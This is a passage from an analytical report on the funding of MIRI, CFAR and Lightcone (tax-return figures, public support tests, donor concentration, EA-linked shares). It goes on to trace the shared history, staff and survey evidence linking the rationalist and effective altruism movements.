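Public support percentage = (gifts − excess) ÷ total support

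A charity passes if the result is at least one-third. With 10% or more it can still pass by explaining its circumstances.

Suppose a charity receives $10 million in support over five years, half from one foundation and half from thousands of small donors. The line is $200,000, so $4.8 million of the foundation's money is excess and public support is 52%. If four foundations had each given $1.25 million instead, the excess would be $4.2 million and public support would be 58%. The charity would depend much less on any one foundation, but its public support would be only six percentage points higher.

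The line doesn't apply to government bodies or publicly supported organizations, so a gift from another public charity normally counts in full. This usually includes gifts from donor-advised funds, because the legal donor is the charity that runs the fund. If a billionaire gave the $5 million in the example through such a fund, public support would be 100%. Charities can also leave "unusual grants" out of the calculation.

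### MIRI's returns

The figures below come from ProPublica and, for the percentages, from MIRI's returns. Each percentage covers the five years ending in the year shown.

| Year | Contributions | Total income | Net assets at year end | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $5.52 million | $5.71 million | $8.91 million | – |
| 2019 | $4.55 million | $4.76 million | $8.62 million | – |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.84 million | $9.56 million | – |
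| 2021 | $25.77 million | $25.56 million | $29.61 million | 61% |
| 2022 | $1.60 million | $1.91 million | $23.76 million | 60% |
| 2023 | $1.20 million | $1.86 million | $19.66 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $0.60 million | $1.53 million | $15.24 million | 66% |

Public support rose to 74% in 2023 although contributions fell by a quarter. The likely reason is that 2018 dropped out of the five-year period, along with some large gifts.

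The percentages also leave out most of the money MIRI received in 2021. It reported $25.8 million in contributions that year but only $5.3 million on Schedule A. The missing $20.46 million is almost certainly that year's two cryptocurrency gifts, which MIRI seems to have treated as unusual grants. MIRI had announced the gifts as worth $19.97 million, about $492,000 less than the missing amount, and it reported a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets in 2021. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) says that MIRI records donated coins at their value on the day of the gift, so a small fall in price before it sold them would account for the difference.

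If MIRI had included the two gifts, its public support for 2020 to 2024 would have been roughly 35% to 46%, so it would still have passed the test, though perhaps only narrowly.

Schedule A also understates how much Open Philanthropy gave. For 2020 to 2024, the line was about $361,000 and the total excess was $4,378,600, so no donor subject to the line can have given more than about $4.74 million. But Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant alone was $7.7 million. Unless the form contains a mistake, at least $3 million of that grant probably reached MIRI through a public charity or a donor-advised fund. Similarly, the 2022 return implies that no such donor gave more than about $9.7 million over five years, but Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants totaled $10.4 million.

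MIRI's audits show that grants made up 59% of its contributions in 2022 and 77% in 2023, but they don't name the grantmakers. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists $6.25 million in donor-restricted money at the end of that year, or 41% of MIRI's net assets. Most of this was probably the last part of the MKR gift, which MIRI couldn't spend until 2025. By the end of 2025, restricted money had fallen to about $195,000, according to the *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

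Mixing audits with tax returns can produce strange results. MIRI's 2022 income was $1.9 million on its tax return but minus $0.5 million in its audit, mainly because the auditors included losses on investments that MIRI still held.

### The returns of CFAR and Lightcone

CFAR's tax returns include Lightcone's earlier finances but combine them with those of CFAR's workshops and other work. The table uses CFAR's *Form 990* (2021) for 2020, CFAR's *Form 990* for 2021 and 2022, Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality* for 2023, and Siviq for 2024.

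| Year | Charity | Contributions | Total income | Net assets at year end | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CFAR | $1.62 million | – | $2.41 million | – |
| 2021 | CFAR | $4.36 million | – | $3.25 million | 89% |
| 2022 | CFAR | $11.15 million | $11.65 million | $4.73 million | 76% |
| 2023 | CFAR | – | $9.09 million | – | – |
| 2024 | Lightcone | $1.57 million | $1.58 million | $0.76 million | Not required |

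If Open Philanthropy and FTX gave equal amounts, each supplied about a third of Lightcone's funding in 2022, although CFAR's 76% for that year suggests a wide base of donors.

CFAR's total assets are even more misleading. They rose from $4.4 million to $26.1 million in 2022, the year Lightcone bought Lighthaven. But CFAR owed $21.4 million by the end of the year, so its net assets grew by only about $1.5 million.

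In 2023 Open Philanthropy's $2.96 million grant to Lightcone equaled 33% of CFAR's income, if CFAR recorded the whole grant that year. Buterin and McCaleb each gave about 11%.

Lightcone's own 2024 return shows expenses of $818,217, far below its actual costs, because CFAR still employed most of Lightcone's staff. CFAR billed Lightcone for some of their time, so adding the expenses on the two charities' returns would count those payments twice.

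As a new charity, Lightcone doesn't have to pass a public support test in its first five years. Unlike MIRI's test, the one Lightcone uses excludes gifts from "disqualified persons", such as insiders and certain large donors. Lightcone reported $158,765 from such people in 2024. It also reported a grant of exactly that amount to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, apparently the company that holds Lighthaven. Either Lightcone passed the money directly to the company or someone entered the figure in the wrong place.

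### The largest share and the Herfindahl index

The largest-donor share is the biggest donor's gifts divided by all gifts. It shows how much a charity would lose if that donor left, but nothing about the others. The Herfindahl index takes every donor into account. To calculate it, square each donor's share of the total and add the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 1 if one donor gives everything and close to 0 if thousands give small amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of donors who, giving equal amounts, would produce the same concentration. For example, if four donors each give a quarter of the money, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

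Moskovitz's $10 million was 61.3% of the $16.3 million in MIRI's latest round, the anonymous donor's $2.9 million was 17.8%, and SFF's $1.6 million was 9.8%. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.42. The 350 or so people who gave the other $1.8 million add almost nothing to this sum, because their average gift of about $5,100 is 0.03% of the total. MIRI's funding was therefore as concentrated as it would be with 2.4 equal donors.

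| What to count | Total | Largest share | Index | Equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the gifts | $16.3 million | 61% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| All the gifts, treating the 350 people as one donor | $16.3 million | 61% | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| One-third of Moskovitz's gift and all the others | $9.6 million | 35% | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| All except Moskovitz's gift | $6.3 million | 46% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| The December fundraiser only | $3.4 million | 47% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
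| Contributions from 2020 to 2024 | $36.8 million | 42% | 0.25–0.30 | 3.4–4.0 |

MIRI would still be very dependent on a few donors without Moskovitz. The anonymous donor would then have the largest share, at 46%, and in the December fundraiser alone SFF supplied 47%. Over the five years to 2024, the largest donor was the anonymous person who gave the MKR. (The range for those years depends on whether the money from unidentified donors came from many people or just one.)

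Counting Moskovitz's gift as if MIRI would spend it over three years, as in the third row, makes the funding look much less concentrated. The same choice affects older grants. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant in 2017 equals 21% of MIRI's contributions for that year if we count one year of it, but 64% if we count the whole grant.

Neither measure shows whether a charity already has the money, as MIRI does with Moskovitz's gift, or could still lose it. The index also treats donors as separate even if the same event, such as a fall in Anthropic's value, might make several of them stop giving.

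### Lightcone's donors and customers

Lightcone publishes too little donor data to calculate an exact concentration index. Of the $3.1 million it received in donations in 2025, about $1.1 million came from outside its fundraiser, probably mostly from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

If Tallinn paid half of what SFF recommended, SFF's share was about $655,000, or 21%. If SFF provided the whole $1.1 million, its share was 35%. Assuming nobody gave more than $100,000 to the fundraiser, Lightcone's index was between 0.07 and 0.15, the same as if it had 7 to 15 equal donors. Lightcone's donations were therefore much less concentrated than MIRI's, although Lightcone was in far greater danger of running out of money.

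Rent from Lighthaven needs a separate calculation because most of it goes on running the campus. Adding the $3.2 million in rent to the donations would reduce SFF's share to between 10% and 17%, and make Lightcone's funding look safer than it is. MATS alone paid 37% of the rent in 2025, which gives a concentration index of at least 0.14 for the campus's customers. Measuring donations also leaves out the influence that Tallinn's loan gives him.

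The latest fundraiser may have relied on fewer people. In March 2026, the donation page for LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects showed $1,404,191 from 64 supporters. The average was about $22,000, roughly seven times the average in the previous fundraiser. But the page covers only one way of giving, and its count may omit some donors.

### How much of the money is EA-linked

The table below shows the EA-linked share of MIRI's contributions under both definitions. It counts Moskovitz and his foundation as one donor. The last row also counts the largest anonymous donor in each period as EA-linked, to show how much the share depends on that donor's classification.

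| Definition | 2020 | 2021 | 2020–2024 | December 2025 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 59% | 17% | 24% | 61% |
| Broad | 63% | 34% | 37% | 71% |
| Broad, plus the largest anonymous donor | – | 94% | 79% | 89% |

For 2020 and 2021, the calculation assumes that MIRI received Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant in two equal parts, as planned. MIRI can't have recorded the whole grant in 2020, because its total contributions that year were slightly smaller. The broad figures for those years include Buterin and BERI but not SFF, whose earlier grants are hard to assign to particular years. Adding all the SFF funding counted on the EA Forum up to July 2022 would raise the five-year figure by at most about two percentage points.

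The narrow share depends much more on the choice of year than on the choice of definition. It fell from 59% in 2020 to 17% in 2021 because the two cryptocurrency gifts more than tripled the contributions MIRI received, while Open Philanthropy's payments probably stayed the same. A single year can therefore make MIRI look either dependent on effective altruism or independent of it. The five-year figure is fairer, but it still depends heavily on the unidentified MKR donor. If that donor works closely with EA organizations, the broad share rises from 37% to 79%.

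Lightcone's EA-linked share has fallen much further than MIRI's. The narrow share fell from about two-thirds in 2022 to about 14% in 2025, if all of the $1.1 million that didn't come from SFF came from the EA Infrastructure Fund. The broad share for 2025 was about 35%, plus whatever came from individual donors with EA ties. A five-year figure for Lightcone would be mostly guesswork, because CFAR's returns don't separate Lightcone's donors from CFAR's own.

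### Money that is easy to count twice

Matching grants are the easiest to count twice. SFF's announcement for 2025 includes $1,607,000 for MIRI, and MIRI reported $1.6 million in matching money from SFF that winter. These are almost certainly the same grant, because MIRI gives two totals for its fundraiser, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437, and the second is exactly what donors gave plus $1,607,000. Adding SFF's published grant to MIRI's total would therefore count that money twice.

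For Lightcone, the bigger risk is counting money it never received, because SFF's published recommendations include matching pledges and the half that Tallinn withholds. Open Philanthropy's grants could also be counted twice, because Good Ventures publishes its own list of them. The two lists give different amounts for MIRI's 2020 grant, so someone could mistake it for two grants and nearly double the total.

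The number of donors is uncertain too. MIRI's estimate of 350 is probably too low because of how MIRI counts anonymous donors, and some of the $1.8 million came from companies that match their staff's donations.

Late gifts can distort estimates of MIRI's reserves. MIRI recorded some December 2025 donations under 2025 even though they arrived in early 2026. Its audited net assets of $12.4 million at the end of 2025 should therefore include the $1.8 million from individual donors. Adding the two large gifts of early 2026 brings the total to $25.3 million if the year-end figure also includes SFF's match, or $26.9 million if the match has to be added separately.

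## How far the two movements share founders, staff and ideas

LessWrong supplied many of effective altruism's first members, people have worked for organizations in both the rationalist and effective altruism movements, and the EA Forum runs on LessWrong's software. These ties are harder to count than grants, because one person can belong to both movements and an idea can reach someone by several routes.

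### What early effective altruism took from LessWrong

*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) traces EA to at least four overlapping communities that converged between 2008 and 2012. One consisted of the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, and another of GiveWell and Good Ventures. A third met on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, who want to increase total well-being as much as possible. The fourth was the Oxford group around MacAskill and Toby Ord, which produced Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. If Anthis is right, the rationalists helped start effective altruism.

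People in the rationalists' circle were also the first to use the name "effective altruism". *How old is the effective altruism movement?* mentions a 2003 entry called "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started about the Singularity. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote about what you must do "if you want to be an effective altruist" in a post on scope insensitivity, the habit of caring about as much for 2,000 drowning birds as for 200,000.

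The movement probably got its name in Oxford. According to *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, a book chapter by MacAskill, 17 people chose it by vote on December 3, 2011, when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* explains that the Oxford group was growing and that 80,000 Hours had widened the group's interests from charity to how to live ethically in general. The name took time to spread. In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who also posted on LessWrong, still leaned toward "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" in *A Name for a Movement?*, and a year later he noted that people had settled on "Effective Altruism".

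The two movements exchanged ideas. Carl Shulman, who was active in both communities, was commenting on GiveWell's blog by the end of 2007. In early 2009 Anna Salamon, who now leads CFAR, explained GiveWell to Yudkowsky in a comment on LessWrong.

Early surveys of effective altruists found that people had most often first heard of EA through LessWrong, friends or Giving What We Can. Respondents gave more to MIRI than they gave to GiveWell in unrestricted gifts. But the organizers advertised the surveys on LessWrong and in Facebook groups, and one organizer thought they had reached a quarter to a half of all effective altruists and a larger share of LessWrong's readers. The results therefore probably overstate LessWrong's role.

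LessWrong also helped to interest effective altruists in existential risk. *EA Survey 2020* found that respondents' average rating of global poverty had fallen steadily since 2015, while their ratings of AI risk and animal welfare had risen. Some of this shift may come from changes in who answered. LessWrong can't have caused it alone, because its share of EA's newcomers was shrinking in the same years. By then EA's own organizations were spreading concern about existential risk.

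### The Future of Humanity Institute

Many of the arguments about existential risk came to EA from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, which was part of both movements. Its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had argued in 2003 that the future could contain so many people that even slightly reducing the chance of extinction would be worth more than almost anything else. FHI helped to start LessWrong in 2009. Ord worked there, and in 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism merged its Global Priorities Project into FHI.

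FHI closed in April 2024, after the university had stopped it from hiring and raising money. Habryka called it one of the best intellectual institutions in history and wrote that he had based much of his life plan on considerations people had discovered there. He hoped to build an "FHI of the West" at Lighthaven. The closest existing equivalent he could think of was a research team at Open Philanthropy. By December 2025 he thought the "FHI of the West" label was probably wrong, though a few scholars were living and working at Lighthaven.

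### People who worked on both sides

Habryka ran the first EA Global, the Centre for Effective Altruism's main conference, and led the team that made it a yearly series with thousands of guests. By late 2024 he had also spent five years as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which helps effective altruists give away their money. He closed the Lightcone Offices partly because of his doubts about EA, but six months later he was still working with the fund's other managers, answering the public's questions in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023). He said there that Open Philanthropy seemed especially short of staff for AI alignment grants, the kind that excited him most.

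Others also moved from rationalist projects to effective altruist ones. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, joined Open Philanthropy, and Amy Willey Labenz went from the Singularity Summit to EA Global.

According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the EA Forum began using LessWrong's code in 2019. Sharing code is a weaker tie than sharing a manager, because the programmers who wrote the code don't decide what the EA Forum publishes or whom it bans. Both sites would still work if they stopped cooperating.

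Younger people's careers are often harder to assign to either movement. For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving asked several people how they got into the field. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and discovered both LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He attended ESPR, a summer program on rationality, and then joined the EA group at Cambridge. He expected to go into finance until a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try AI safety without first being certain about it. He later interned at FHI.

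Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, also read Yudkowsky's novel and LessWrong at school, but he did not expect human-level AI soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. When he ranked the influences on his career, he put his university's EA group first and the novel fourth. Rachel Weinberg started in effective altruism and later moved toward the rationalist community. She ran the 2024 Manifest festival at Lighthaven and now works at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*.

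Bergal picked these stories to show that recruitment works, so they are not typical. But they suggest a division of labor in which people discover the ideas in rationalist writing and change careers after joining an EA group. Bergal speculates that meeting others in person leads people to seriously consider a career they had only read about. Habryka has a similar view, and estimates that new LessWrong readers who become active contributors usually take three to four years to do so, with a lot of time spent in person.

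### Open Philanthropy's surveys of 2020 and 2023

Open Philanthropy tried to measure these influences in the surveys it used to evaluate LessWrong and its other grantees. In fall 2020 it invited 242 people to fill out the first questionnaire, and 217 did. Its advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity had recommended most of them. The advisers looked for people who did, or might do, the work Open Philanthropy thought most important for humanity's long-term future, and whose careers had begun to look valuable since mid-2017. Some of the advisers worked at organizations the questionnaire asked about. Each respondent received $200 for probably about three hours' work.

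Survey respondents were asked how much each of 34 organizations, authors and meeting places had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. The survey also included open questions. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points, and averaged them when a respondent chose more than one for the same item. For example, somebody who chose both "helped" (3 points) and "slightly hindered" (minus 1) added 1 point to that item's score.

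Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* put seven influences at the top across several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second tier with OpenAI because they did well on some measures and worse on others. No item earned more than a tenth of the points. Respondents were also more likely to dislike the rationalist items or say they had been hindered by them, though some of those items still scored well overall.

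In the 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy asked people to name, without prompting, their four most important influences, and later to choose four from a long list.

| Influence | Named without prompting, out of 329 people | Chosen from the list, to the nearest 5 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| EA Global conferences | 38 | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
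| LessWrong | 12 | 40 |

Few people mentioned LessWrong until they saw it on a list, when its count more than tripled. The list made little difference to the count for Yudkowsky's writing. People may forget a website where they read many authors over several years more easily than they forget one author or a single career call.

Among the unprompted answers that at least five people gave, the rationalist ones (Yudkowsky, Lightcone with LessWrong, Scott Alexander and ESPR) got 68 mentions. The EA ones (university groups, 80,000 Hours, the EA conferences, the EA Forum, the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill, Singer and Ord) got 246, or 3.6 times as many. Some of the university groups were about AI safety and not EA, but the ratio is still 2.4 to one if all university groups are left out. Bostrom and FHI, with 21 mentions, could be counted with either movement.

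### What the choice of respondents hides

These figures can't show what share of the field came from each movement. Open Philanthropy found its respondents through people it knew, and in 2023 partly through the organizations whose recruiting it wanted to assess. The respondents knew who was asking, and 60% of them named at least one program that Bergal's team funded. A researcher who entered the field through LessWrong alone and had no contact with EA funders was probably less likely to be invited. The surveys also miss anyone whom LessWrong or an EA group had put off completely.

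Neither survey covers the years before 2015, when LessWrong was most important to EA, or the rush of interest after ChatGPT. Rose thinks most of the effects in the first survey date from 2015 to 2018, and Bergal says the second mainly covers 2020 to 2022. In a comment that Lightcone quoted in its 2024 appeal, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that he would not be surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post. He based this on occasional conversations, a worse method than a survey, but he was talking to a different set of people.

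The wording of the 2020 survey is an even bigger problem for judging whether the two movements have separate lineages. Open Philanthropy asked when people had first heard of "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", which it defined to include the parts of rationalist thought about improving the world. That definition was reasonable for a funder comparing grants, but it treats the two movements as one. Even so, 13 of the 217 respondents mentioned that they had discovered two groups of ideas separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and learned only later that they were connected. The true number is probably higher, because Open Philanthropy didn't ask about this.

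### How many people claim both labels

The EA Forum's wiki page *history of effective altruism* describes the overlap between the communities as large and continuing. The overlap is hard to measure because neither movement has a membership list and survey results depend on who responds. Screwtape (2024) reports in *2023 Survey Results* that LessWrong's yearly survey had 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. Screwtape, who ran the 2023 survey, advertised it in one place after another to see how the responses would change. The share of effective altruists among respondents would therefore depend partly on where the survey was advertised.

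EA's surveys are more useful because they have repeatedly asked people where they first heard of the movement. Moss's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 9.6% of all respondents had first heard of it through LessWrong, the same share as through 80,000 Hours. Among those who had joined in 2018 and 2019, however, 80,000 Hours was the largest source, at 17%. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that LessWrong's share had dropped by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, to about 8%, and *EA Survey 2022* found that it had fallen further.

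The number of rationalists in EA may not have fallen, since EA was growing. In 2022, the most common way respondents first heard of EA was personal contact, at 22.6%, and a friend who recommends EA may well be a LessWrong reader. In the older survey that *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* analyzes, 126 people had first heard of EA from friends, and 237 said personal contact had helped get them involved. LessWrong's indirect influence is therefore larger than its share of first encounters, but these surveys don't measure how much larger.

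### The case for two lineages

MIRI and its first donors came before EA, and some people still discover one movement without the other. Rationalists also value saying what is true even when it embarrasses allies, while EA organizations have to consider donors, universities and governments. The greater dislike of rationalist groups in the 2020 survey is consistent with this difference, though respondents could have had many other reasons for it.

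The two movements now differ most sharply over AI companies. Bergal's examples of people doing valuable work include Nanda at DeepMind and Gabriel Wu at OpenAI. A commenter on her post hoped that recent recruiting would send few people to such companies, and called this "a plus not a minus". MIRI wants governments to stop these companies from building superintelligence. Some of LessWrong's writers also fault Open Philanthropy's technical grants. One complained that Open Philanthropy favors experiments and relies on future AI systems to solve alignment, while neglecting the theory people would need to ask those systems the right question.

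The careers of Habryka and Kidd are hard to reconcile with the claim that EA works with AI companies while the rationalists oppose them. So is LessWrong's influence on those companies, many of whose founders read the rationalists. Habryka says that ideas from the site have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early LessWrong poster, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI attended a CFAR workshop in 2015.

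The two sides also sometimes agree about recruitment. Some critics blame recruitment for speeding up the AI companies. On LessWrong, Lightcone Infrastructure's site, Bergal replied that anyone who blames recruitment for this must also credit it with creating a movement that worries about catastrophe. She said her reasons were close to Habryka's.

### The case for one lineage

One view is that the rationalists and effective altruists who work on AI are one community with two sets of institutions. Somebody could read Yudkowsky at school, join an EA group at college, train at MATS in rooms rented from Lightcone and get a job at a group that both SFF and Open Philanthropy fund. That person would have little reason to think of the two movements as separate. Disputes among leaders don't divide neatly by movement either, since Alexander took Anthropic's side against MIRI.

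The view explains much less about effective altruists who don't work on AI. Global poverty was still one of the two highest-rated causes in the 2022 survey, and people who give to GiveWell's charities may never have heard of LessWrong. The view also doesn't explain how Good Ventures could stop funding one half of a single community in 2024 and keep funding the other. Habryka found the boundary "somewhat confusing and unclear", and the rule covered rationalist projects even if they mostly helped researchers who weren't rationalists. But even if the boundary describes the people on either side badly, it has real effects, because a donor can use it to withhold millions of dollars.

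The newest recruits also fit neither case well. Bergal says that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly. Adam Kaufman, for example, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, made most of his close friends there and met Buck Shlegeris at a retreat. He now works for Shlegeris at Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving funds many university groups, but a student can join one like Kaufman's without becoming an effective altruist or a rationalist.
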